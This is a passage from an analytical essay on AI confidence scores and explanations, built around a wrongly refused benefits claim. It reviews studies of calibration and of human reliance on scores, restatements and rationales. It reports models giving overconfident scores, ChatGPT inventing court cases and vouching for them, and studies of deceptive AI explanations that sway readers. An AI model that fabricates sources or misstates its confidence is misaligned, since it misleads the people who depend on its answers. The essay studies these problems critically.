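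Even with the better-sorted scores, the caseworker can't tell which fact to check. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same limit within a single answer. A chain of reasoning often has one unreliable step among many sound ones, and a score for the whole chain can't show which step it is.

A score that is calibrated overall can also be too high for the people it matters to most. Suppose the office scores 1,000 refusals at 87%, and 870 of them are right. The refusals are right for 810 of the 900 claimants with regular pay (90%), but for only 60 of the 100 who had received a one-off payment. The woman with the back pay is in the second group, where 40% of refusals are wrong.

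The claimant cannot dispute the score either. If she proves that the refusal was wrong, the office can answer that it was only 87% sure and expected 13 errors in 100 cases. No single outcome can refute a score between 0 and 100. An auditor with a thousand cases could show that the scores were too high, but a claimant has only her own case. She could, however, disprove a factual statement such as "Household income is 1,620 euros" if it were wrong.

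### How well today's scores match the facts

ffrench-Constant and colleagues wrote 200 multiple-choice questions for *ConfidenceBench*, published in July 2026, and kept them private so that no model could have trained on them. Fifty needed spatial reasoning and fifty needed precise arithmetic. Another fifty asked for a particular word in a well-known book, such as the fifth word of a given chapter. The last fifty were practically unknowable, like the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Each of the 15 models answered every question three times.

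The baseline is a guesser who picks one of four options at random and states 25% confidence. The guesser is right a quarter of the time, so the expected Brier score is 0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25² = 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, at 0.103, and five models did worse than the guesser.

But this comparison is unfair to a model that is right about half the time, because the Brier score also depends on accuracy. The term q(1 − q) is largest when q is 0.5, so a model that is right 60% of the time and always gives 60% confidence has a Brier score of 0.24, well above the guesser's 0.1875. A stricter comparison uses a constant confidence equal to each model's own accuracy, like the flat 80% in the example. The last column below gives the Brier score for that constant, calculated from the accuracy the paper reports.

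| | Accuracy | Brier score | Brier score of a constant equal to accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 |

Claude Opus 4.1 was one of the five models that did worse than the guesser, yet its scores carried some information. Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores were no more useful than a constant score. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite would have done far better with a constant, because nearly all its scores were either near 25% or between 80% and 100%, and they had little to do with whether it was right. It was also one of the newest models in the test, so a recent release date doesn't guarantee useful scores. The volunteer improved most on a constant score,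 but this was one person with internet access and a minute per question.

The preregistered study by Michael and colleagues at Berkeley and the University of Southern California covers 11 older models from 2024 and 2025, such as GPT-4o, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Across six sets of questions, the models' stated confidence averaged 88%, but only 79% of their answers were right. They were overconfident on hard logic problems from law school admission tests, while nearly all were underconfident on easier science and reading questions.

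The LifeEval test varies the difficulty of a question while keeping the subject the same. It gives a model a person's sex and an age the person has reached. The model guesses the age at death and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Official life tables supply the real probability. For guesses within one year, the models stated 34.2% on average, while the real probability was 9.6%. For guesses within 20 years, they stated 80.5%, while the real probability was 92.0%. The models' confidence rose as the task got easier, but by less than the real probability did, a pattern psychologists had long known in people as the hard-easy effect. Scores are therefore most inflated on the hardest questions, where a warning would be most useful to a user.

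Reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, did much better on LifeEval than other models. Their stated confidence correlated with the real probability at 0.94, against 0.48 for the other models, and their average calibration error was 0.037, against 0.150. The other models rounded 91% of their scores to a multiple of five, so they rarely gave scores as specific as 84% or 86%.

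Newer models have since replaced nearly all of those in both studies, and other measurements from 2026 show that calibration varies widely between models. *The Dunning-Kruger Effect in Large Language Models* (Ghosh and Panday, March 2026) reported an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.726 for Kimi K2, which answered only 23.3% of the questions correctly. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (September 2026) compared models from six companies on questions that they answered as agents. GPT-5.6-sol gave almost every answer a confidence score of 90 or more. Those scores averaged about 98, but about 82% of the answers were right. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated on the standard version of the questions and mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried.

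The gap is much larger on research mathematics. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, all of which it gave at least a 50% chance of proving or disproving. Its average estimate was 61.7%, and it resolved about 10%. That is a remarkable result for open conjectures, but the estimates predicted it poorly. Their Brier score was 0.351 (lower is better), while a flat 10% estimate on every problem would have scored about 0.09. The selection method probably widened the gap, since choosing problems with high estimates also favors those where the model has overestimated its chances.

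Training can improve confidence scores. Guo and colleagues rewarded a model with 2p − p² for a right answer at confidence p and penalised it by p² for a wrong one. The expected reward is highest when p equals the model's real chance of being right, for the same reason as with the Brier score. The model's ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049, while its accuracy hardly changed. Wang and colleagues trained another model with a similar reward. Its calibration improved but its discrimination did not, because it had learned to switch between a few high scores. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a harder set of mathematics problems than on an easier set, yet its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. They improved both calibration and discrimination by first teaching the models to use the whole range of scores.

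A 90% confidence score means different things depending on the system and on how hard the question is. To interpret the score, a user needs to know how often the system was right in the past when it gave 90% confidence on similar questions, which few products show.

### What people do with a score

People respond to confidence scores. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy found in 2020 that participants tended to trust a model's recommendation when its confidence was above 80% and became sceptical when it was below 60%. Cau and Spano pooled data from 242 people who judged loan and job applications with AI advice. When the advice was right, a high score nearly tripled the odds that a participant also decided correctly. For participants who saw general explanations of the model, this works out to a rise in correct decisions from about half to nearly three-quarters. The result covers only correct advice,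 so it shows that people follow high scores. Following them would hurt people whenever a high score came with wrong advice.

In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five options each. Participants answered alone, then saw advice from a simulated AI labelled high, medium or low confidence, and could change their answer. The advice was right on ten puzzles. Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on puzzles where the confidence was "calibrated" and by 2 points where it was "miscalibrated".

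The 20-point gain needs careful reading because the researchers used "calibrated" in an unusual sense. They counted a label as calibrated if right advice came with high confidence or wrong advice with low confidence, as happened on eight puzzles. On those eight, a participant who simply followed the label would have accepted all the right advice and rejected all the wrong advice. No real system separates right from wrong that perfectly. The flat 80% in the earlier example is perfectly calibrated in the normal sense, but it would not have helped these participants choose which advice to accept.

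The labels were misleading on the seven miscalibrated puzzles and a good guide on the other eight. Every participant saw both kinds mixed together, so the labels were hardly better than chance overall. The experiment also had no group without labels. It shows how strongly people follow a confidence label, whether or not the label is reliable, but it can't show how much they would gain from adding a realistic, well-calibrated score to advice that had none.

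In the study, miscalibrated confidence labels did the most harm when the system was right but unsure. People who had started with a wrong answer tended to keep it, and the study's measure of this tendency was more than eleven times as high on miscalibrated puzzles as on calibrated ones. Participants also rated advice as more useful when its label was high (2.48 on a four-point scale, against 1.87 for low), while calibration made much less difference (2.21 against 2.09). A company that tuned its product to such ratings would have a reason to raise the confidence scores.

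Fregosi and colleagues used words rather than numbers because people interpret the same number differently. Some earlier studies had treated 75% as high confidence and others as medium. Their paper also cites a contrary result from Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, who reported in 2022 that making an AI look more confident than it was could improve people's decisions, because people don't take probabilities at face value. That may work for a simple task with a reliable system, but a user who later learns that the office inflated its scores on purpose has good reason to ignore them.

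### When the reader has to guess the score

Most chatbots show no confidence score, so people infer one from how the answer sounds. Steyvers and colleagues measured how accurate these inferences are. Across their two main experiments, 301 people read answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o and estimated the chance that each answer was right. They could not see the model's token probabilities, which separated right from wrong answers with an AUC between 0.746 and 0.781. With the models' normal explanations, participants' estimates had an AUC of only 0.589 to 0.602, a little better than chance (0.5), so the text left out much of the available information about the models' reliability. On the multiple-choice questions, participants also thought the models were more accurate than they were.

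The researchers then varied the length of the explanations and how sure they sounded. For GPT-3.5, long explanations had a median of 115 words and short ones 34, while the shortest gave only the answer with a phrase such as "I am not sure". Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, with an AUC of 0.54 for the long versions and 0.57 for those without any reasons. These models are now several generations old, but the problem lies at least partly with readers, who seem to have taken length as a sign of quality.

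When the wording matched the model's confidence, people's estimates came closer to the truth and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The researchers simulated this by keeping only the judgments in which the wording happened to match. Participants' own answers to the questions did not improve. On the multiple-choice questions, they picked the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right in 33% of cases, while the model would have been right in 39% of those cases. They had learned to recognise a doubtful answer, but they didn't know the right one and had no way to look it up.

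In a 2024 experiment reported in *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues asked 404 people yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any resource, including the internet. Most participants also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on half of the questions. When the AI never hedged, participants gave the same answer as it did 80.9% of the time, and 63.9% of their answers were correct. When half of the AI's answers began with a phrase like "I'm not sure, but", agreement fell to 74.8% and accuracy rose to 72.8%. People who never saw the AI's answers did slightly better, at 74.2%. Impersonal wording, such as "There is uncertainty, but", had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

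The researchers placed the hedges regardless of whether the answer was right, so the hedges gave no information about errors. They probably worked as a general warning. Even on answers without a hedge, participants in the first-person group were correct more often than those in the group without hedging. They also reported more internet searches on the answers that had a hedge.

A warning of this kind helps when the system is often wrong, as this one was. In the first-person group, correct responses rose from 43.6% to 52.0% when the AI hedged a wrong answer and fell from 92.2% to 89.2% when it hedged a right one. If those differences held for other systems, random hedging would help only where the AI was right less than about 74% of the time. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, it would reduce correct responses by more than two in every 100. The participants also wanted to use the hedging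 system less. A good system needs to hedge selectively, which again requires discrimination between its right and wrong answers.

### Scores and explanations together

A user might want both a confidence score to show how far to trust an answer and an explanation to show why the system gave it. Papantonis and Belle (2025), in *Why not both?*, tested this combination with 112 people who predicted whether a person earned more than $100,000 a year. Participants first answered on their own and then saw a model's prediction. One group saw only the prediction, and a second also saw the model's confidence. A third saw the prediction, the confidence and the model's success rate for each kind of answer, and a fourth saw all of this plus charts of how much each feature had counted. The model was right on 75% of the selected cases.

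Every group that saw confidence scores was more accurate than the model alone, while the group that saw only predictions was not. The authors conclude that scores were enough to raise accuracy, and that explanations added understanding. People who had seen the explanatory charts were better at naming the features that mattered, saying what would change a prediction, and predicting the model's output. The same test also covered spotting the model's errors, but the authors don't list that among the gains.

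The evidence on accuracy is weaker than that conclusion suggests. The group that saw only predictions improved most over its own first answers, while the two groups with the most information did not improve significantly, perhaps because they had started out better. The clearest pattern is that people in three of the four groups became significantly more accurate when they were unsure and the model was confident. When both were confident, accuracy fell slightly. The drop was significant only in the group with explanations, perhaps because seeing an explanation next to a high score led a few people to stop thinking.

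Cau and Spano found mixed effects too. When the AI was wrong and its confidence was low, explanations of the individual prediction made some participants less likely to copy the error and others more likely. The data included only 133 such decisions, so this finding is tentative at best. Neither study supports replacing the score with an explanation or shows that providing both is reliably better than providing the score alone.

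### The case for scores

Scores are more valuable to someone who has thousands of answers and can't check them all than to someone who wants to know whether a single answer is right, which is the situation much of the criticism so far assumes. A score takes almost no effort to produce and a second to read, whereas a rationale takes time on every case. A score that discriminates well also shows the user which answers to check first. In the example with scores of 96% and 64%, checking the lower-scoring half of the answers caught 90% of the errors. If the scores are also calibrated, they give the chance of error, which a reader needs to decide whether a rationale is worth the time.

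Before anyone sees an answer, software can use its confidence score to decide whether to look up more evidence, pass the question to a stronger model, decline to answer or send the case to a human. Guo and colleagues tested a related approach. They trained a model to insert a marker whenever a step in its reasoning looked unreliable, and a small program used the marker and the model's internal state to decide whether to retrieve documents. The share of wrong answers sent to retrieval rose from 15% before training to 88% after it, and about five in six of the answers sent after training were wrong. Because the marker appears in the middle of the reasoning, it also gives some indication of where the problem is, which a final score does not.

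The case for using confidence scores to sort large numbers of outputs is strong, and nothing else in a typical interface takes so little effort. But it depends on the errors having low scores. In the harder version of the test in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, GPT-5.6-sol gave 26 wrong answers that came with a score, and only four of them scored below 90. Low scores were usually justified, since four of the five answers below 90 were wrong, but a reviewer who checked only those five would have missed 22 errors.

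A case that reaches a reviewer with only a low score still needs a full investigation. An explanation of the uncertainty, such as those Warren and colleagues tested, could shorten that investigation. The cases that never reach a reviewer are the bigger risk. The benefits office could reduce that risk by sending caseworkers every refusal that scores below a cutoff and a random sample of those above it. The woman's refusal, at 87%, might well have been above the cutoff. Checking the sample would show how often high-scoring refusals are wrong, and whether they are wrong more often for claimants with irregular pay.

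## Explanations that repeat the answer and explanations that help check it

A caseworker who opens a sampled refusal may find a one-sentence explanation under the score. If it only repeats the refusal, he can't use it to check anything, but he may still feel that he has seen a reason. The best-known evidence that an empty reason can satisfy people comes from an experiment at a photocopier.

### An empty reason at the photocopier

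Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978), in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, tested 120 people who were about to use a copying machine at the City University of New York. An experimenter with 5 or 20 pages asked each person for permission to go first. Some people heard only the request. Others also heard a real reason, "because I'm in a rush", and the rest heard "because I have to make copies", which is true of everyone who wants to use a copying machine. The researchers counted the favour as small if the experimenter had fewer pages than the other person and large if the experimenter had more.

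| Share who agreed | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small favour | 60% | 93% | 94% |
| Large favour | 24% | 24% | 42% |

Langer and colleagues concluded that people follow a script for small favours, agreeing to a request if it comes with anything phrased as a reason, without paying attention to what the reason is. When the favour is large, they do pay attention, and a reason that adds no information works no better than giving no reason.

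Popular accounts often leave out the large favours. Gelman (2024), in *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness*, pools the small and large favours and gets compliance of 37.5% with no reason, 50% with the empty reason and 62.5% with the real one. The gap between the first two is 12.5 percentage points, with a standard error of about 11, so it could easily be due to chance. For small favours alone the gap is 33 points, but it rests on 14 of 15 people agreeing when given the empty reason and 9 of 15 when given none. Gelman points out that with groups this small, any significant difference was bound to look huge, and that the researchers had many possible differences to look at.

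Folkes repeated the setup with other reasons in *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1984). People complied less often with "because I don't want to wait" than with "because I feel really sick", so they must have been listening. Two further studies, with 42 and 96 people, failed to reproduce the 1978 result, although their wording was not identical. Langer and colleagues replied that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not. This claim is much weaker than the popular one, but it still matters for a caseworker on his two-hundredth refusal of the week, who is probably less mindful than usual.

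### Empty explanations from software

Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tested the idea on a mock-up of a nutrition app. Thirty people with IT backgrounds planned meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. The app recommended salad for lunch. Ten participants saw no explanations. Ten read explanations that only restated the answer, such as that the recommendation would bring the best result "since it was calculated by the algorithm". The other ten read that the app had worked out calories and nutritional values from the mother's details, and saw how certain it was.

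On a five-point scale, median agreement with "I trust the algorithm and its recommendations" was 3 among people who read no explanations, 4 among those who read restatements and 5 among those who read real explanations. On four other questions about trust, both groups that read explanations had a median of 4. Eight of the ten people who read only restatements agreed that the explanations made the algorithm more understandable. Four people in each of these two groups chose the salad, while nobody in the group without explanations did.

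With ten people per group, these numbers are suggestive at best. The comparison is also flawed because readers of the restatement learned that the salad would bring the best result, and the group without explanations apparently did not. The four people who chose the salad after real explanations said they did so because of the app's high certainty, so a confidence score persuaded them.

Later experiments had conflicting results. In *Explaining Recommendations in E-Learning*, Ooge, Kato and Verbert randomly assigned 37 pupils aged 13 to 18 to three versions of a website that recommends maths exercises. Pupils who read that an exercise was recommended "because this is what Wiski's algorithm calculated" trusted the site no more than those who read no explanation. Real explanations, which gave the number of attempts the pupil would probably need and a chart of other pupils' attempts, raised a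 combined trust score above that of both other groups, but did not significantly raise trust as measured by a single direct question.

*Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) reviews further results on both sides. Pias and colleagues found that restatements strongly increased agreement with an AI classifier, while Bingjie Liu found that restatements increased trust only when people believed the explanation came from a human.

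A larger experiment suggests that an AI's verdict often influences people more than the explanation that comes with it. Sergeeva, Sergeeva and colleagues (2023), in *Right, No Matter Why*, had 300 people in the United States rate ten statements about health, read an AI's verdict on each, and rate them again. The AI was wrong on half of the statements. One group saw only "true" or "false". Another also read poor explanations, which were vague, off the subject (for example, about cats when the statement was about humans) or in favour of the opposite verdict. A third also read plausible explanations written by ChatGPT.

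Averaged over the ten statements, 58% of participants moved toward a verdict with no explanation, 60% toward one with a poor explanation and 69% toward one with a plausible explanation. So a poor explanation barely changed the verdict's influence.

### Choosing a pension age

Trust and agreement don't show whether people learned anything from an explanation. Shymanski and colleagues also measured learning, with 189 people who chose the ages at which imaginary people should start drawing Social Security, the US public pension. Someone who starts later gets a higher monthly payment for fewer years, so the best age depends on how long the person lives. For couples, it also depends on how the two pensions interact. Hardly any participants described themselves as experts.

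Three groups of 63 people practised on ten scenarios and saw the best filing ages after each one. The first group saw nothing more. The second also read a restatement, such as "Filing at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run for this individual." The third also read an informative explanation, which for the same person was that a long lifespan makes it worth filing later to increase the monthly payments. All three groups then took a test of ten new scenarios without explanations. Their accuracy bonus shrank by a quarter of the maximum for each year of error.

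| | No explanation | Restatement | Informative explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in practice (years) | 3.23 | 3.36 | 2.95 |
| Average error in the test (years) | 2.87 | 3.05 | 2.52 |
| Reduction in error | 11.3% | 9.3% | 14.5% |

People with informative explanations had significantly lower test error (p = 0.0025) and higher bonuses (p = 0.0075) than people with restatements. Restatements did not help. In an equivalence test, the average errors of the restatement group and the group without explanations were within half a year of each other.

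It is less clear whether informative explanations are better than none. They led to significantly higher bonuses (p = 0.036), but the reduction in test error was not significant (p = 0.073). People without explanations still saw the right ages during practice, so they could work out part of the pattern. The benefit was also modest, with the type of explanation accounting for about 6% of the variation in test error. People who had read informative explanations still missed the best age by an average of two and a half years.

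The experiment is good evidence that informative explanations teach people more than restatements do. It didn't test whether explanations help people catch wrong answers, because every age it showed participants as the best one was correct.

### What satisfaction ratings miss

After the test, the two groups that had read explanations rated their satisfaction with the AI agent that supplied them. Their ratings were equivalent to within half a point on a seven-point scale, although one group had learned more. Shymanski and colleagues conclude that surveys alone aren't enough to distinguish a useful explanation from an empty one.

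This result is limited because two of the three statements that made up the rating were about enjoyment, such as "I enjoyed the AI agent", and people can enjoy an agent that teaches them nothing. People also rated whether the explanations had helped them understand the scenarios and how well the practice had prepared them for the test. On these two ratings, the researchers could not show that restatements and informative explanations differed or that they were equivalent. Restatements also did not make people more satisfied with the practice than no explanation did.

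Ratings of helpfulness and of the practice did rise as test errors fell, with correlations of −0.32 and −0.39. But participants filled in the survey after a test that showed them their error and bonus on every answer, so those who did well may have rated everything before it more generously. Shymanski and colleagues also describe a 2021 study by Chromik and colleagues, in which people given too little explanation overrated their understanding, then lowered their rating after taking a test.

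People can give higher ratings to explanations that don't show how an AI reached its answer. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), participants said after each question whether an explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They rated the model's own written reasoning lowest, as helpful in 56.5% of responses. They gave the highest ratings to explanations that a separate process had written afterwards to support the answer, regardless of how the AI had reached it.

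People's opinions of an explanation are also a poor guide to how much it influences them. In the health experiment, 42% of the people who got poor explanations complained about their quality, yet between 41% and 79% of that group moved toward the AI's verdict, depending on the statement. Participants' stated trust in the system was at best moderately correlated with how far they changed their ratings, and the correlation was weakest when the explanations were plausible.

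Ratings have some value. The pupils on the maths website rated real explanations higher than empty ones, and people are unlikely to read explanations they dislike. But a company that chose between two explanations by satisfaction alone might keep the less useful one. It would do better to measure appropriate reliance. Eiband and colleagues suggest including a group that reads restatements, because comparing an explanation with no explanation can't separate the effect of the content from the effect of having text to read. Warren and colleagues used such a control group in their fact-checking experiment.

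### A test for restatement

One way to recognise a restatement is to ask how often the same text would appear if the answer were wrong. The calculation here is the author's illustration, with invented numbers. Suppose the benefits system is right on 80% of its refusals, so the odds that a given refusal is right are 4 to 1. When the caseworker learns something new, the odds become

new odds = old odds × (chance of seeing this if the refusal is right ÷ chance of seeing this if it is wrong)

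Statisticians call the fraction in brackets the likelihood ratio. The office prints "This claim does not meet the conditions for support" under every refusal, right or wrong, so both chances are 100%, the ratio is 1, and the odds stay at 4 to 1. The caseworker should remain 80% confident.

Now suppose he searches the file for a document that supports the refusal. He finds one for 90% of right refusals and 30% of wrong ones. Finding one has a likelihood ratio of 3, which raises the odds to 12 to 1, or about 92%. Finding none has a ratio of 10% to 70%, or one seventh, which lowers the odds to 4 to 7, or about 36%. In 1,000 refusals, the numbers are:

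| | Right refusals | Wrong refusals | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| He finds support | 720 | 60 | 92% |
| He finds none | 80 | 140 | 36% |
| All refusals | 800 | 200 | 80% |

The 780 refusals at 92% and the 220 at 36% average 80%, so a search that can raise the caseworker's confidence must also be able to lower it. An explanation that makes people more confident in every answer doesn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

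The caseworker gets the ratio of 3 from the search, not from reading a sentence that sounds well supported. Sergeeva and colleagues had ChatGPT write arguments for both verdicts on every health statement, then showed participants only one side. Because ChatGPT could supply a plausible argument whether the verdict was right or wrong, the presence of one had a likelihood ratio of about 1. A verdict with an argument still influenced people more than a bare verdict did. Readers could have learned something by checking a fact in the argument, and about a quarter of the participants asked for the sources they would have needed to do so.

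The office could estimate the ratio for a particular check by trying the check on old claims whose correct outcome is known. A quicker test, which needs no numbers, is to put the sentence under another refusal, for a claimant whose circumstances are completely different. If the sentence still fits, it probably just restates the refusal.

### Four ways to repeat an answer

The experiments include several kinds of restatement. "Filing at 70 produces the most benefits" paraphrases the answer. "This is what Wiski's algorithm calculated" mentions a method without describing it. For one couple, Shymanski and colleagues' restatement listed the relevant factors (benefit amount, age, expected longevity and marital status) but did not explain how they led to the recommended ages. Another kind puts the confidence score into words.

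Here is an invented example of each from the benefits office, with a rationale that could replace it.

| Form | Restatement | Rationale |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "This person is not entitled to support, so we refused the claim." | "Support is only for people who pay rent. The claim form states that this person owns the flat." |
| Score in words | "The system is very confident that this refusal is correct." | "The tenancy agreement and the landlord's letter both show that the tenancy ended in March. The claim is for April." |
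| Generic method | "We based this decision on many factors." | "The savings limit is 10,000 euros. The bank statement for May shows 12,400 euros." |
| Feature list | "Main factors: income, household size, postcode." | "The income limit for two people is 1,500 euros a month. The payslip total is 1,620 euros." |

The phrase "very confident" adds nothing if the reader has already seen a score of 87%, because it only restates the score in words. Without the score, the phrase can be informative, provided the system uses it more often for right answers than for wrong ones.

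The same is true of text that repeats data already on the screen. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, asked two language models to judge how far off a forecast of a household's electricity use was likely to be. The models chose the right range 41.7% of the time when they saw the data, each feature's contribution and the forecaster's past accuracy. When they also saw a fluent written account of those figures, they were right 39.2% of the time, not a significant difference. The models were standing in for human readers, so the experiment is weak evidence of how people would react. But the account described numbers the models already had, so it is hard to see how it could have helped much.

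Someone who turns the feature list into a rationale will leave out the postcode, because no rule connects it to the refusal. They should find out why the list included it, since a feature list can be a poor rationale and still be the only sign of a fault.

### What a useful rationale contains

Shymanski and colleagues wrote their informative explanations to fit guidelines from Miller's 2019 review of social science research on explanation. In their summary, Miller concluded that explanations should be conversational, contrastive and useful. *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* (2025) has a similar list, drawn from earlier research, in which good explanations address why the system made one decision and not another, allow follow-up questions, and suit what the user already knows.

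Someone who wants to check an answer needs four things from a rationale: the facts of the case, the rule or evidence applied to them, the nearest alternative and why it lost, and what would change the answer. For the woman with the back pay, it might read:

- The March payslip shows a total of 1,620 euros, and the claim form lists two people in the household.
- The limit for two people is 1,500 euros of regular income a month.
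- The system did not approve the claim because it treated the whole payslip total as regular income.
- The claim would qualify if more than 120 euros of the total were a one-off payment.

The caseworker might not spot the error from the first two lines, but would know from the last two to check the payslip for a one-off payment.

Readers can use the rule to test whether the facts support the answer. *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 1,192 people in which misleading explanations were less persuasive when the conclusion did not follow from the reason given. If the office leaves the rule out, readers have to guess how the facts lead to the answer, and their guess may make a bad argument look sound.

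In a yes-or-no decision, the nearest alternative is the other answer. When there are more options, the rationale has to include the one that came close. Shymanski and colleagues' informative explanation for one couple is a good example. Both spouses will live long, which would normally mean waiting until 70, but the spouse with the smaller pension will receive spousal benefits, which stop growing at 67. That spouse should therefore file at 67. A participant who expected 70 can see which step they missed and that the answer might change if the two pensions were closer in size. Someone who has been refused something can use the same kind of information to seek a new decision.

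Contrastive explanations have the practical advantage of staying short. Winikoff generated 1,000 random decision structures for software agents and compared the number of reasons in full and contrastive explanations. The typical contrastive explanation stopped getting longer once the full one had more than about ten reasons.

Participants in Winikoff's experiment with the pancake robot and the rescue drone did not consistently prefer contrastive explanations. They preferred the contrastive version in two scenarios and the full version in two, with no significant preference in the other two. They rated the two versions about equally for quality in all six. Winikoff also cites an experiment by Kaptein and colleagues in which explanations made people less likely to follow a system's recommendations. Kaptein and colleagues speculated that the explanations told people things they already knew.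 If so, repeating the obvious may sometimes reduce people's trust in a system.

Winikoff's experiment did not test whether contrastive explanations help people find errors, and there is less evidence on that question. The most relevant result he mentions is from a study of self-driving vehicles by Omeiza and colleagues. People who read contrastive explanations understood the vehicle no better than people who read ordinary "why" explanations, but they were significantly better at working out who was accountable for a collision or near miss.

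## Convincing explanations of wrong answers

Even if the caseworker's screen had shown a household income of 1,620 euros, a limit of 1,500 euros and a link to the payslip, the refusal would still have been wrong. A rationale with real figures is harder to doubt than "income too high". A language model can also argue fluently for nearly any answer, as ChatGPT did in the health experiment by Sergeeva and colleagues.

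*Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (Sarkar, 2024) describes why chatbots can so easily give convincing explanations of wrong answers. When a user asks a chatbot to explain its answer, the model generates the explanation the same way it generated the answer, by predicting one likely token after another. It doesn't look up a record of the calculation behind the answer. Sarkar's example is the New York lawyers who filed a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. They had asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, and it replied that the case was real and could be found in legal databases such as Westlaw.

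Readers often take such detail as a sign of truth, just as they took length in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues. Danry and colleagues had people rate news headlines or trivia statements as true or false, read an AI's verdict, and revise their rating if they wished. For a false headline about an event that Planned Parenthood had supposedly announced, the deceptive explanation described a nationwide bus tour with a stop in Raleigh. Deceptive explanations changed beliefs more than wrong verdicts without explanations did, and were more persuasive than honest explanations. Doing well on a test of reflective thinking did not necessarily protect people.

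The comparison with honest explanations may be unreliable. One sample item counts "The black box in a plane is black" as true and pairs it with a "deceptive" explanation that the box is bright orange, but flight recorders really are orange. If the experiment included many items like this, it would have overstated how well deception works.

### Judging answers to exam problems

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, May 2026) tested whether high school graduates could judge if an AI's answers were right. Each participant saw eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology, with answers from DeepSeek R1, a model that writes out its reasoning. Four of the eight answers were wrong. Most participants knew enough to follow an explanation but not enough to solve the problem. They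 earned 25 cents for each correct judgment.

Five groups of 25 people took part. The first saw only the answers. The second also saw the reasoning trace, the text the model wrote while working on the problem. The third saw a summary of the trace, which is what most AI companies show their users. The fourth read an argument that the answer was right, and the fifth read arguments for and against it. A separate model wrote these arguments afterwards.

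| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| One-sided argument | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

These numbers only partly support the abstract's claims that traces and one-sided arguments make people accept more answers whether or not they are right, and that only arguments for and against help people tell right answers from wrong ones. People who read the traces accepted no more wrong answers than people who saw only the answer, and they made as many correct judgments as people who read both sides. The acceptance rate was about 21 points higher for right answers than for wrong ones, both among people who read traces and among people who read both sides,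 compared with 6 points higher among people who saw only the answer.

People who read both sides were more sceptical overall, which helps when accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one.

"False trust", the share of accepted answers that were wrong, was highest, at 47.3%, among people who saw only the answer, although Palod and colleagues state that traces and one-sided arguments increased it. They attribute the result for the answer-only group to the participants' limited knowledge of the subjects.

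The groups were also small. Each judged about 100 wrong answers, so the difference between 54.2% and 58.0% is about four judgments. A rough calculation, not in the paper, gives a standard error of about 7 points for the difference between two groups. The largest difference in wrong answers accepted, between one-sided and two-sided arguments, is 11 points and could easily be due to chance. There is somewhat better evidence that traces and one-sided arguments led people to accept more right answers, since those differences are about two standard errors.

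Participants' ratings of the traces were a poor guide to whether the answers were correct. They accepted 86.7% of answers when they rated the trace as helpful, compared with 35.6% when they rated it as unhelpful. Yet only 55.8% of their judgments were correct when they found the trace helpful, compared with 66.7% when they didn't. A trace that seemed clear apparently made people less careful.

### Arguments for and against

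Two-sided explanations are still a promising idea. Sarkar suggests that a chatbot asked for an explanation should say that it can't explain its own behaviour, then give arguments for and against its answer. Si and colleagues tested a similar format in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness Except When They Are Convincingly Wrong* (2024). Fok and Weld describe a version in which the system presents evidence for and against several options but recommends none, so the person has to decide.

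In the benefits office, the argument against the refusal could include a possible one-off payment, while the argument for it would only repeat the figures that led the system to the wrong answer.

But a model can also write a fluent argument against a right answer. In the exam experiment, people who said they already knew how to solve a problem judged 80.0% of answers correctly when they saw only the answer and 61.5% when they also read arguments for and against it. This group was small, so the difference may be chance, but it is consistent with arguments sometimes talking people out of right answers. Half of the answers in the experiment were wrong. If a system is right 95% of the time, nearly all of its arguments against its own answers will support the wrong side, and giving them equal space may make the answers look more doubtful than they are.

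A reader of two opposing arguments still has to work out which one is right. Without a way to check, they may choose the better-written one.

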